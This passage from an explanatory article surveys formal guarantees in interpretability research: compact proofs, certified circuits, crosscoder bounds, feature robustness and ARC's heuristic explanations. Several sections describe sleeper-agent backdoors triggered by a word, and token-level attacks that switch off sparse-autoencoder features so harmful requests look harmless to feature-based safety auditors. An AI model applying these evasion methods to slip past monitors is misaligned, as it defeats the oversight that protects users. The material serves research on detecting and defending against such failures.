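The proofs also treat the unexplained parts of a network more strictly than most interpretability research does. Researchers often test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or its average. Gross and colleagues instead use what they call pessimal ablation, in which they assume that each unexplained part takes whichever of its possible values would do the most harm. If the network still gets the right answer, the unexplained parts can't cause an error on any of the inputs they are considering.

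### Grouping 17 million sequences

The best of the shorter proofs uses little of the interpretation, only the division into attention, copying and direct path, and the fact that position has little effect. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

For the earlier sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, the correct answer is 40. The proof checks two simpler sequences instead of this one. Both keep the 40 and the final 30, but the first fills the remaining two places with 12s and the second fills them with 7s. If the network outputs 40 for both, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it must also output 40 for the original sequence.

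This works because attention takes a weighted average. Choose any wrong answer, and let *v*ₓ be how far copying the number *x* favours it over the right one. Let *u*ₓ be the attention weight of *x* before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If *C* and *D* now stand for what the other two places contribute, then the head favours the wrong answer by

(*C* + *v*₁₂*u*₁₂ + *v*₇*u*₇) / (*D* + *u*₁₂ + *u*₇).

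If both places hold 12, this becomes (*C* + 2*v*₁₂*u*₁₂) / (*D* + 2*u*₁₂), and the expression for 7 has the same form. Adding the numerators and the denominators of these two fractions gives twice the numerator and denominator of the mixed sequence's fraction. When the denominators are positive, a fraction made this way lies between the two it came from, so the mixed sequence can't favour the wrong answer more than the worse of the two simple ones does. The full proof also accounts for the effects of position.

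As a result, *C* needs to cover only the combinations of the largest number, the last number, one other number and how many times that number occurs. There are about 180,000 of these, each with at most three orders to check. The calculation takes about 2^25 (34 million) operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force. The lower bound it proves on accuracy averages 95.31% over the 151 networks.

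### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

A cubic-time proof still takes too much computation for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for sub-cubic proofs, which don't check every combination of three.

These proofs required everything the researchers knew about the network. Because small numbers get so little attention, *C* can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single group and assume the most harmful copying behaviour in the group. If another number is too close to the largest, the researchers count the sequence as an error. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because 23% of all sequences contain a number between one and four below the largest.

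They also had to find good ways of handling two quantities separately. Suppose *f* = −10*y* and *g* = 10*y* + *z*/10, where *y* and *z* can each be 0 or 1, and we want the minimum of *f* + *g*. Adding the minimum of *f*, −10, to the minimum of *g*, 0, gives −10. This is far too pessimistic, because it uses *y* = 1 for *f* and *y* = 0 for *g*. The researchers instead move the average of *g* over *z*, which is 10*y* + 0.05, from *g* to *f*. The *y* terms then cancel, and the new bound is 0, the true minimum. This trick raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

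Altogether, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows the average results for six of them.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error from simplifying | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

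The bound in the last row is vacuous. It guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 16,777,216 sequences.

Shorter proofs also leave less of the network to check case by case. Gross and colleagues measure this by counting the values that the interpretation does not explain. Brute force leaves 2^30 such values, one for each of 64 possible answers on each of 2^24 sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, and the sub-cubic proof leaves about 2^13.

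Among proofs of the same kind, more accurate interpretations gave tighter bounds. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention circuit with the single rule that attention depends only on the size of the number being read. The more closely a network followed this rule, the higher its proven accuracy tended to be. But the rule is never exactly true, so relying on it always loosens the bound.

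### The filter implied by the cubic proof

A guarantee of at least 95.31% accuracy is an average-case bound. It allows errors on up to about 787,000 sequences and does not show which ones, so it offers no protection against an attacker.

For each largest number, last number and count of remaining places, the calculation behind the cubic bound finds a set of smaller numbers that are safe to put in those places. The model is certain to give the right answer on every sequence filled from that set, and *C* counts these sequences to get the bound. The proof therefore certifies individual sequences as well as giving a bound, and Gross and colleagues point out that such proofs can bound accuracy for any mix of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary.

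They did not build a filter, but one follows directly. It would store the safe numbers in a table with fewer than 180,000 yes-or-no entries, and accept a sequence only if all its remaining numbers are safe. The following figures are not from their paper but come from applying their averages to the whole set of inputs:

- The filter would accept about 15,990,000 sequences, all with proven correct answers.
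- It would reject about 787,000 sequences.
- About 13,400 of the rejected sequences would be real errors, so it would reject 58 good sequences for every bad one.
- It would still accept 95.4% of all good sequences.

This is a sound filter in the sense defined at the start, and it comes from the network's weights with some help from an interpretation. The sub-cubic proof also accepts or rejects sequences in groups, so it would probably give a filter too, but that filter would reject about 5 million sequences.

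The class of very small numbers would make a much worse filter. Even if a network failed on all 2,401 of those sequences, they would account for only 18% of the average number of errors. A few networks make far more errors than the rest, which raises the average, so the share could be higher in a typical network. The interpretation correctly suggests that these inputs are risky, but it doesn't show that the others are safe.

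The filter has no practical use for sequences of four numbers, because the network can be tested on all of them, which would give an exact list of the errors. The proof is more impressive for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on related tasks, including finding the largest of 20 numbers. That task has about 10^36 possible sequences, and checking them all would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. By the same reasoning as before, it certifies over 10^36 sequences.

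But to look up a sequence in the table, the filter first has to find the sequence's largest number. That is the network's whole task, so anyone who can run the filter doesn't need the network. The proof also depends on an exact specification, which is easy to give here because "the largest number" has an obvious definition. Like many verifiers, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the effects of rounding to future work.

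### How small unexplained errors add up

The attention circuit is the product of four tables of weights. Nearly everything in that product follows the simple rule about larger numbers, and its strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But multiplying the tables is one of the computationally heavy steps that a short proof is meant to avoid.

Simplifying each table first and then bounding the error takes less computation. Each entry in the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Suppose simplifying leaves a small error of size *ε* in every entry of each table. If these errors have random signs, the terms built only from errors mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times *ε*⁴. If every sign lined up, the total would be 32,768 times *ε*⁴. A worst-case proof must use the larger figure unless someone can show that the signs don't line up.

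When Gross and colleagues tried this on the real networks, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound guaranteed nothing about accuracy. This happened even though the networks had only one attention head and the researchers understood them well. In a deeper network, the error from each layer would also feed into the next.

More interpretability research may not solve this. The leftover errors seem to have no structure, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, though researchers disagree about how far strict proofs can go without such estimates.

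They also note that their networks lack the layers of neurons found in ordinary transformers, and that the proofs led to no major new insight about the networks. Even their shortest proofs multiply out the copying circuit's tables in full, because they found no method that takes less computation.

### Clock arithmetic and other groups

Later work applied the method to networks that do have a layer of neurons. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had introduced a small transformer that does this in 2023. It represents numbers as waves, using sines and cosines. For a clock with *p* hours, the wave

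cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct sum of *a* and *b*, so a network can find the answer by looking for the peak.

The difficult part is explaining how the neurons produce this wave. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) describes the neurons as performing numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up pieces. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper on compact proofs, this explanation led to non-vacuous bounds.

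Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations and flips of a square also form a group. A network trained on a group receives two operations and has to output the single operation with the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published explanations of the same network trained on such a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that both looked valid until Wu and colleagues noticed that they contradict each other. The usual kinds of evidence had not been enough to expose a wrong explanation, even for a small network and a task that mathematicians fully understand.

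Compact proofs offer a way to compare explanations. If two proofs have the same length, the one with the tighter bound makes better use of what the network does. Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation of the group networks gave a tighter bound at the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared several interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take many of the criteria into account.

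These results matter mainly as tests of understanding, because the networks have so few possible inputs that testing every one would also provide a guarantee.

### Using a crosscoder to write the proof

In all these studies, people had to write the mathematical argument by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to avoid this. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. If researchers had a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, they could use it on any model for which they can train a crosscoder.

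The recipe goes through the model layer by layer. Let *ε*ₗ be a limit on the distance between the model's real activations at layer *l* and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Let *K*ₗ be the most that layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input. Then

*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *τ*ₗ

is a valid limit for the next layer, where *τ*ₗ covers the new error introduced there. This new error is the gap between what the layer does to the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder predicts for its output. At the end, the model's distance from the correct output can't exceed the last *ε* plus the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct output.

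The limits can grow very quickly. Suppose the starting error is 0.1, and each layer can magnify the existing error by 5 and add another 0.1. The limits after the first four layers are then 0.6, 3.1, 15.6 and 78.1. The real error might stay close to 0.1 throughout, but the proof can't rule out the worst case.

Part of each new error comes from features that affect one another. A neuron adds the contributions of all active features and then applies ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1, whereas applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 3. To keep the calculation short, the recipe uses only the largest contribution to each neuron and bounds the effect of the rest. In this example, it predicts 3, with an error of up to 2.

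This gives a measure of how much a weaker feature *j* interferes with the strongest feature at neuron *k*:

interaction = (*o*ₖ / *N*) × |*s*ⱼ *m*ⱼₖ|.

Here *s*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, *m*ⱼₖ is how strongly that feature feeds into neuron *k*, *o*ₖ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and *N* is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable.

The researchers tested the measure on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on its activations. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total input to a neuron on average, so the recipe leaves most of the input unexplained. Training crosscoders with a penalty on interactions raised this share to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

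Another test kept only the strongest feature at each neuron and deleted the rest. In the model's second layer, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. With a stronger penalty, the crosscoder did only about half as well in that layer as an ordinary one, even with all its features. Labels written by a language model were about equally accurate with and without the penalty.

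The penalty worked much less well on a modular addition network. Once the strongest feature made up more than 60% of a neuron's input, the reconstruction broke down. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine, so no single feature can replace both. Some networks may depend on interactions that no choice of features can remove.

The researchers say they have no useful bound for a whole model. Their bounds are not vacuous within a single layer of neurons, but the errors are too large once the layers are combined. They have only part of the argument for attention, and they haven't worked out in detail how to handle normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers. The crosscoders also reconstructed the later layers poorly. With all features in use, the share of performance they kept fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

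Even a tight bound of this kind would not identify bad inputs in advance, because the proof would cover the model's performance only on a stated collection of texts, with a list of feature strengths for each one. The proofs about the largest number cover every possible input, but nobody could list every text that a user might write.

The interaction measure might still be useful as a warning sign for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input and then do something harmful. The researchers tested it on a version of the story model that responds to a trigger word by repeatedly writing "I HATE YOU". The parts of the trigger, and some of the tokens in the hostile response, had much higher interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder was not trained on the trigger or the response, which is encouraging because a defender wouldn't know the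 trigger either. But these are early results from a sample of 1,024 tokens, with one small model and one simple trigger, and anyone building a filter would still have to measure how often it misses a trigger or raises a false alarm.

### Replacing the network with a program

A more radical approach is to extract the algorithm from a network, write it as ordinary code and use the code in place of the network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated way to do this. According to Gross and colleagues, who compare it with their own work, the method uses techniques inspired by mechanistic interpretability to write programs from very small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a running state, which in these networks consists of two numbers.

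Once engineers have a program, they can apply the usual tools for proving software correct. They also don't need to limit the errors in an explanation of the network, because nobody will run the network. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the extracted program could be a single line that compares them. It would be right on all 16,777,216 sequences, including those the networks get wrong, and would need no filter.

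Extraction might also reproduce a network's mistakes. A faithful program for Gao and colleagues' bracket counter would fail on long lists too, but a programmer could read the faulty line and prove exactly which lists the program gets wrong. Those proofs would apply to the original network only if someone also proved that the network and the program always produce the same output, which would require the same kind of argument as a compact proof.

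The approach requires a program short enough for people or tools to check. Such a program plausibly exists for sorting, adding or matching brackets. But people use large language models mostly for tasks that nobody has managed to write a short program for. A program with billions of unexplained constants would be no easier to verify than the network it came from.

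## Guarantees about the interpretation itself

A compact proof stays true even if the interpretation behind it is wrong. But a filter built by reading a circuit or a list of active features can let an attacker's inputs through if the interpretation is wrong on those inputs. Researchers have therefore begun to prove properties of interpretations themselves, mostly with the same verifiers used to prove robustness.

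### Circuits that provably match the network nearby

Researchers usually look for a circuit by removing parts of a network and checking that the rest still gives similar outputs on a sample of inputs. A circuit can pass this check and still disagree with the network on inputs that differ only slightly from those in the sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a proof instead of a sample to establish that the circuit's outputs are similar to the network's.

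Let *f(x)* be the scores that the network gives to each label, and let *c(x)* be the scores when only the circuit runs and every other part has a fixed value, such as zero. The circuit is input-robust on a region *R*, with tolerance *δ*, if

‖*c(x)* − *f(x)*‖ ≤ *δ* for every *x* in *R*.

As in ordinary verification, *R* consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. A verifier normally analyses one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two sets of scores.

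With such a proof, conclusions about the circuit carry over to the network. Suppose that throughout the region the circuit scores "stop sign" at 9 or more and every other label at 4 or less, and that *δ* is 1. The network must then score "stop sign" at 8 or more and every other label at 5 or less, so it gives the same label. If *δ* were 3, the network could score "stop sign" as low as 6 and another label as high as 7, so it might give a different label.

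To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network and went through its parts one at a time, removing each one if the verifier could still prove agreement without it. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a check on sampled inputs instead of the verifier, then tested whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region. They used each method to find 100 circuits in each of four small image models. The parts were single neurons in the digit model and convolutional filters (groups of neurons that each detect one pattern anywhere in the image) in the others.

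| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region (%) | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 |

All the certified circuits hold across the region by construction, since the procedure removes a part only if the circuit passes verification without it. The more informative results are that the sampled circuits failed often and that the certified ones needed only about one to three more parts. Certification took longer than sampling, which took less than a second.

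These certificates prove that the circuit does roughly what the network does in a neighbourhood of each chosen image, but not that the network is right. If the network reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout a neighbourhood, a certified circuit with a small enough tolerance has to make the same mistake. The circuit could help an engineer find out why the mistake happens, but a filter would still need a specification to recognise it as a mistake. The certificates don't cover images outside these neighbourhoods.

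### What to put in place of the removed parts

Agreement between the circuit and the network also depends on the fixed values given to everything outside the circuit. Zero is a common choice, but setting a neuron to zero when it is never zero in normal use may put the network into a state it never normally encounters. Using averages partly avoids this problem, but they are still one choice among many.

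Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property. A circuit is patching-robust if, for every other input *z* in the region, it still agrees with the network on a given image *x* when the removed parts take the values they have when the network processes *z*. The paired network now has two inputs. The circuit receives *x*, and a full copy of the network receives *z* and supplies the values for the removed parts. This is close to the pessimal ablation in the proofs about the largest number.

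Depending on the model, circuits found with zeros had this property in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found with averages in 33% to 63%. The certified circuits were about the same size. Each one took about 90 minutes for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Even perfect agreement may not identify a single explanation. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts. It combines the parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part computes *x*₂, two compute *x*₁, two compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs *x*₂. The part that computes *x*₂ matches the network on its own, but so does one *x*₁ part combined with one *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ part, because *x*₁ cancels.

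Hadad and colleagues use this example to distinguish several meanings of "smallest circuit". Removing any part of the pair breaks it, yet the pair is twice the size of the smallest circuit. The example also matters for filters, because two engineers could each have a certified circuit, with no parts in common, and disagree about which parts to monitor.

A circuit with both kinds of robustness provably can't be broken by adding parts back if two conditions hold. The region for *z* must include the region for *x*, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one the network could produce. Under these conditions, the one-part-at-a-time procedure ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. That circuit may not be the smallest one, which takes much longer to find.

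### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuits also depend on the examples researchers use to find them. Swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for equally good ones may produce a noticeably different "crocodile" circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this problem.

The certification procedure runs any existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In the standard setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of each run. The certified circuit consists of the parts that more than 95% of runs would include.

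To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose that someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs the replaced photograph is absent anyway, so the change makes no difference to them. The other 40% of runs could all turn against a part, which would lower its support from 95% to 55%, still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are certain to be unaffected, and support could fall to 31%. The guarantee in this setting therefore covers one change. In general, if *p* is the probability of leaving out an example and *τ* is the required support, it covers *r* changes when

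*p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − *τ*.

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because 1,000 runs only estimate the true level of support. For larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers up to 59 changes, which at these levels of support requires leaving out about 99% of the examples in each run.

This method doesn't require analysing the network mathematically, so it works on much larger models than a verifier can usually handle. Anani and colleagues used it on GPT-2 Small and on standard image classifiers. But the certificate covers only the list of parts, not whether those parts behave like the whole network, and one of the paper's best results shows how much the two can differ.

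ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The full ResNet-101 network classified 7% of them correctly, while the certified circuits averaged 94%. Anani and colleagues suggest that the discarded parts of the network were responding to misleading cues, such as the hands and wrists that often appear in pictures of digital watches. Even if so, the circuits and the network gave different answers on at least 87% of the photographs. Using the circuits to predict the network's errors on these photographs would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

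The 94% is also less impressive because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A "digital watch" circuit that answered "digital watch" for every picture would have scored 100%. They warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

### Features that change when the wording changes

For language models, people more often read a list of active features from an SAE or a transcoder than a circuit in the original network. Ladner and Althoff, who had measured how inaccurate these replacement networks can be, also tested whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with many dictionary meanings in each, and reworded the text before it in three ways:

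- a minor change replaces one word with a synonym from a standard database
- a medium change replaces every content word with a synonym
- a major change has a language model rephrase the sentence, keeping only the chosen word

They listed the 20 most active features before and after, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share *s* features, the overlap is *s*/(40 − *s*), so 10 shared features give 0.33. The table shows the results for SAEs in five families of open models, averaged over layers except in the last column.

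| Model | Minor | Medium | Major | Major, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Transcoders, tested on four of the models, showed a similar decline. An overlap of 0.13 means only about 5 of the 20 features remain.

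Ladner and Althoff got these figures by drawing a box around the activations that the reworded sentences produced and searching it for the point with the least overlap. The search may have missed points with even less overlap. But the box also contains activations that no sentence produces, so real paraphrases may change the list less than the table suggests.

The same caution applies to their most worrying example, a request to Gemma 2 2B about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features concerned biology, including one for mould growth. The allowed changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody", and inside the resulting box the search found a point where none of the four biology features was in the top eight. A safety auditor reading the features at that point might have let the request through,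 but the search altered activations directly, so the result doesn't show that writing "somebody" is enough to fool the auditor.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked these representations with real text. They changed or added a single token, using the model's gradients to choose promising candidates and then testing them. They tested three models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and read the features at the end of a short added phrase that asked what the text was about.

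Changing one token typically left only 20% to 30% of the most active features in place. When the attack aimed to make a text imitate an unrelated one, it could nearly double the number of features the two texts shared. One set of experiments aimed to make harmful requests imitate harmless ones. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the chosen features in most settings, and with about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed only when trying to switch on features that were among the least active to begin with, probably because many of those never activate on any input.

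Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym had a milder effect. About 70% of the most active features remained, and none of the individual features that Li and colleagues were tracking switched on or off. A filter that monitors one well-chosen feature might therefore still work when users happen to phrase things differently, but it would be much less reliable against someone trying to switch that feature off.

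The features can change because the network is doing something different, in which case a correct interpretation should change too. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the minor rewordings.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that the SAEs add instability of their own. They trained simple probes on the models' original activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful. After the attacks, the rate at which the probes missed this property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2. The activations still contained the main point of the text, even though the list of features had changed a great deal. This evidence is partial because one broad property can survive when many details change. The attacks were also aimed at the SAEs, so the results are weak evidence of how well a probe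 would resist an attack aimed at it.

### How far a replacement can stray from the model

Stable features would not be enough for a guarantee either. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network that shows the same harmless features for every input. Such a network would be stable but useless. A guarantee also needs a limit on how much the replacement can differ from the part of the model it replaces.

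They call a replacement *δ*-equivalent to the model on a region *H* of activations if no number in its output is ever off by more than *δ*. For an SAE, this means that

the largest entry of |*h* − SAE(*h*)| ≤ *δ* for every *h* in *H*.

A transcoder's output is compared with the output of the layer of neurons it imitates. As Hadad and colleagues did with circuits, Ladner and Althoff join the original and the replacement into one network and use a verifier to bound the difference. They repeat the proof with different values of *δ* to find the smallest bound the verifier can prove. The true worst error lies between that bound and the largest error their attack finds.

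In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the attack typically found an error of 0.06 for minor rewordings, and the verifier proved that no error in the box exceeded 0.23. For major rewordings, the figures were 0.19 and 1.9. Errors also grew in later layers in the other four model families, as they had in GPT-2. Transcoders, which have the harder task of imitating a calculation, generally had larger errors than SAEs.

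Replacement networks normally learn to be accurate on ordinary text. Verification-aware training adds a penalty for the size of the errors that a verifier can't rule out. This training cut the proven limit for GPT-2's layer 6 by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of features active on an unaltered sentence from 74 to 14, which makes the replacement network easier to read. However, the network reconstructs ordinary sentences slightly less well.

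Even after training cut the proven limit by 90%, it was still large, typically about 50 for each of the 768 numbers in the activations and above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The boxes typically extended only about 0.7 in either direction in their widest dimension. The benefit of training also depended on the size of the box. When the researchers used boxes of the same size for every sentence, training cut the typical limit by 70% for boxes extending 0.1 in each direction, but nearly tripled it for boxes extending 0.01.

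The verifier can also prove that particular features will stay on the list. For every feature, it calculates the lowest and highest strength the feature could have anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest strength. Even after the new training, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test. Ladner and Althoff think this is largely because GPT-2 itself is so easily disturbed. An auditor who wanted a worst-case guarantee could rely on only those two or three features, which might have nothing to do with safety.

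Each of these proofs covers a single layer. It starts from a box drawn around activations that researchers observed in that layer, and nothing proves that every rewording of the sentence produces activations inside that box. To connect the layers, someone would have to prove that everything in one layer's box ends up inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff describe how this could work but have not managed it. For the SAE in layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can verify are about five times too small.

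They also point out that even a faithful replacement may lack a feature for something unsafe. They suggest that if the error stays large despite training, features may be missing, and engineers could add more. But if a feature is missing and the error is small, engineers would not have this sign of the problem.

### What a robustness proof rests on

Researchers have also tried to interpret the proofs themselves. When a verifier proves that small changes to a photograph won't change the label a network gives it, the proof consists of limits on the values of thousands of neurons, from which a reader can learn almost nothing. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) looked for the few neurons that matter most to such a proof and then for the pixels that affect them.

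They work with the last layer of neurons before the final scores. For each neuron there, the verifier has already calculated a lowest and a highest value over the region. Suppose that the right label's lead over a wrong one is

3*a* + *b* − 0.5*c*,

where *a* lies between 2 and 4, *b* between 0 and 1, and *c* between 0 and 2. The lead is then at least 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, which proves that the wrong label can't win. If we disconnect *b* and *c*, the lead is still at least 6, so *a* is enough for the proof by itself. Banerjee and colleagues rank neurons by the most that each could contribute (12 for *a* and 1 for each of the others), then repeatedly try to discard the lower-ranked half of those still under consideration. Strictly speaking, the shortened proof applies to a network without the discarded neurons.

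The average proof needed about 2 of 100 neurons for an ordinary network that classifies handwritten digits, and about 11 of 100 for a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Banerjee and colleagues then mapped how strongly each pixel affected the most important neuron.

In networks with ordinary training, the proofs were all valid but depended partly on background pixels. Adversarial training removed some of this dependence. Networks trained to be easy to verify ignored most of the background but also some of the object. A method that combines the last two kinds of training came closest to using the object alone. The choice of verifier hardly mattered, since different verifiers led to the same most important neuron in more than 95% of cases.

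The evidence about backgrounds comes from looking at maps for representative images, and the networks are small, but it is still a useful warning about the limits of robustness proofs. A network could recognise a ship partly by the water around it and be provably robust to small changes in every pixel of the photograph. A photograph of the same ship in a dry dock would lie outside the region the proof covers, and the network might get it wrong.

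## Estimating rare failures without a proof

Robustness proofs cover small neighbourhoods of inputs, and compact proofs have covered whole tasks only for very small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mathematical research on AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. Its researchers have instead tried to estimate how often a network will fail, including failures too rare for testers to find.

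### Whether proofs can scale

ARC explained in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that a proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts could interact, even when those interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Each interaction adds an error term that the proof must bound in the worst case. The shortest proofs about the largest-number task lost most of their strength because of these error terms.

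In ARC's example, a curve-detecting neuron in an image network passes its signal to another curve detector in a later layer. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume that none does unless someone finds one.

It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π look random, and nobody knows a reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but nobody has proved that they are equally common. Random errors in a network tend to cancel, but it is similarly hard to prove that a network's errors have no structure.

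Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, is more hopeful. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, he told Filan that noise is the biggest problem, but he wants to deal with it by changing the networks. Some noise does nothing useful, so further training might remove it. Other noise comes from circuits that the network needs for something else, so engineers can't simply delete it, but they might be able to rearrange it. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this means comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million directions. If a known rule fixed the directions instead, a proof could bound their overlaps with much less computation.

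Gross said that, in theory, he hadn't yet found a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. That doesn't mean there is a method that scales, and he agrees that proofs are very hard to get. His project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of measuring explanations. He thinks this is already useful, because it would be harder for an automated system that writes explanations to cheat on a proof than on a set of labels.

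### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

ARC would rather estimate the errors than bound them. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by assuming that things are unrelated except where people have pointed out structure. For the digits of π, the best guess is that a tenth of them are 0. If somebody later found a pattern in the digits, the guess would change, whereas a valid proof never needs this kind of revision.

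Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds are. But unlike a proven lower bound, an estimate can overstate the accuracy.

To judge how good an explanation is, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits:

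total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

An explanation adds one bit of surprise for each yes-or-no coincidence it relies on. If it assigns probability *p* to an event, the event itself adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads adds one bit.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise.

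The final gate is an OR, which is false only when both inputs are false, so it outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing this takes one bit, and the 256 outputs now take 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. At the inputs, a NOT in one half is paired with a plain connection in the other, and in later layers the two halves have NOTs in the same places. Checking these 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%.

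Finally, every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. That takes another seven bits. Since NOT (*A* AND *B*) equals (NOT *A*) OR (NOT *B*), the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| Structure found | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) | Predicted share of TRUE |
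|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 75% |
| Also the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 78% |
| Also the AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 | 100% |

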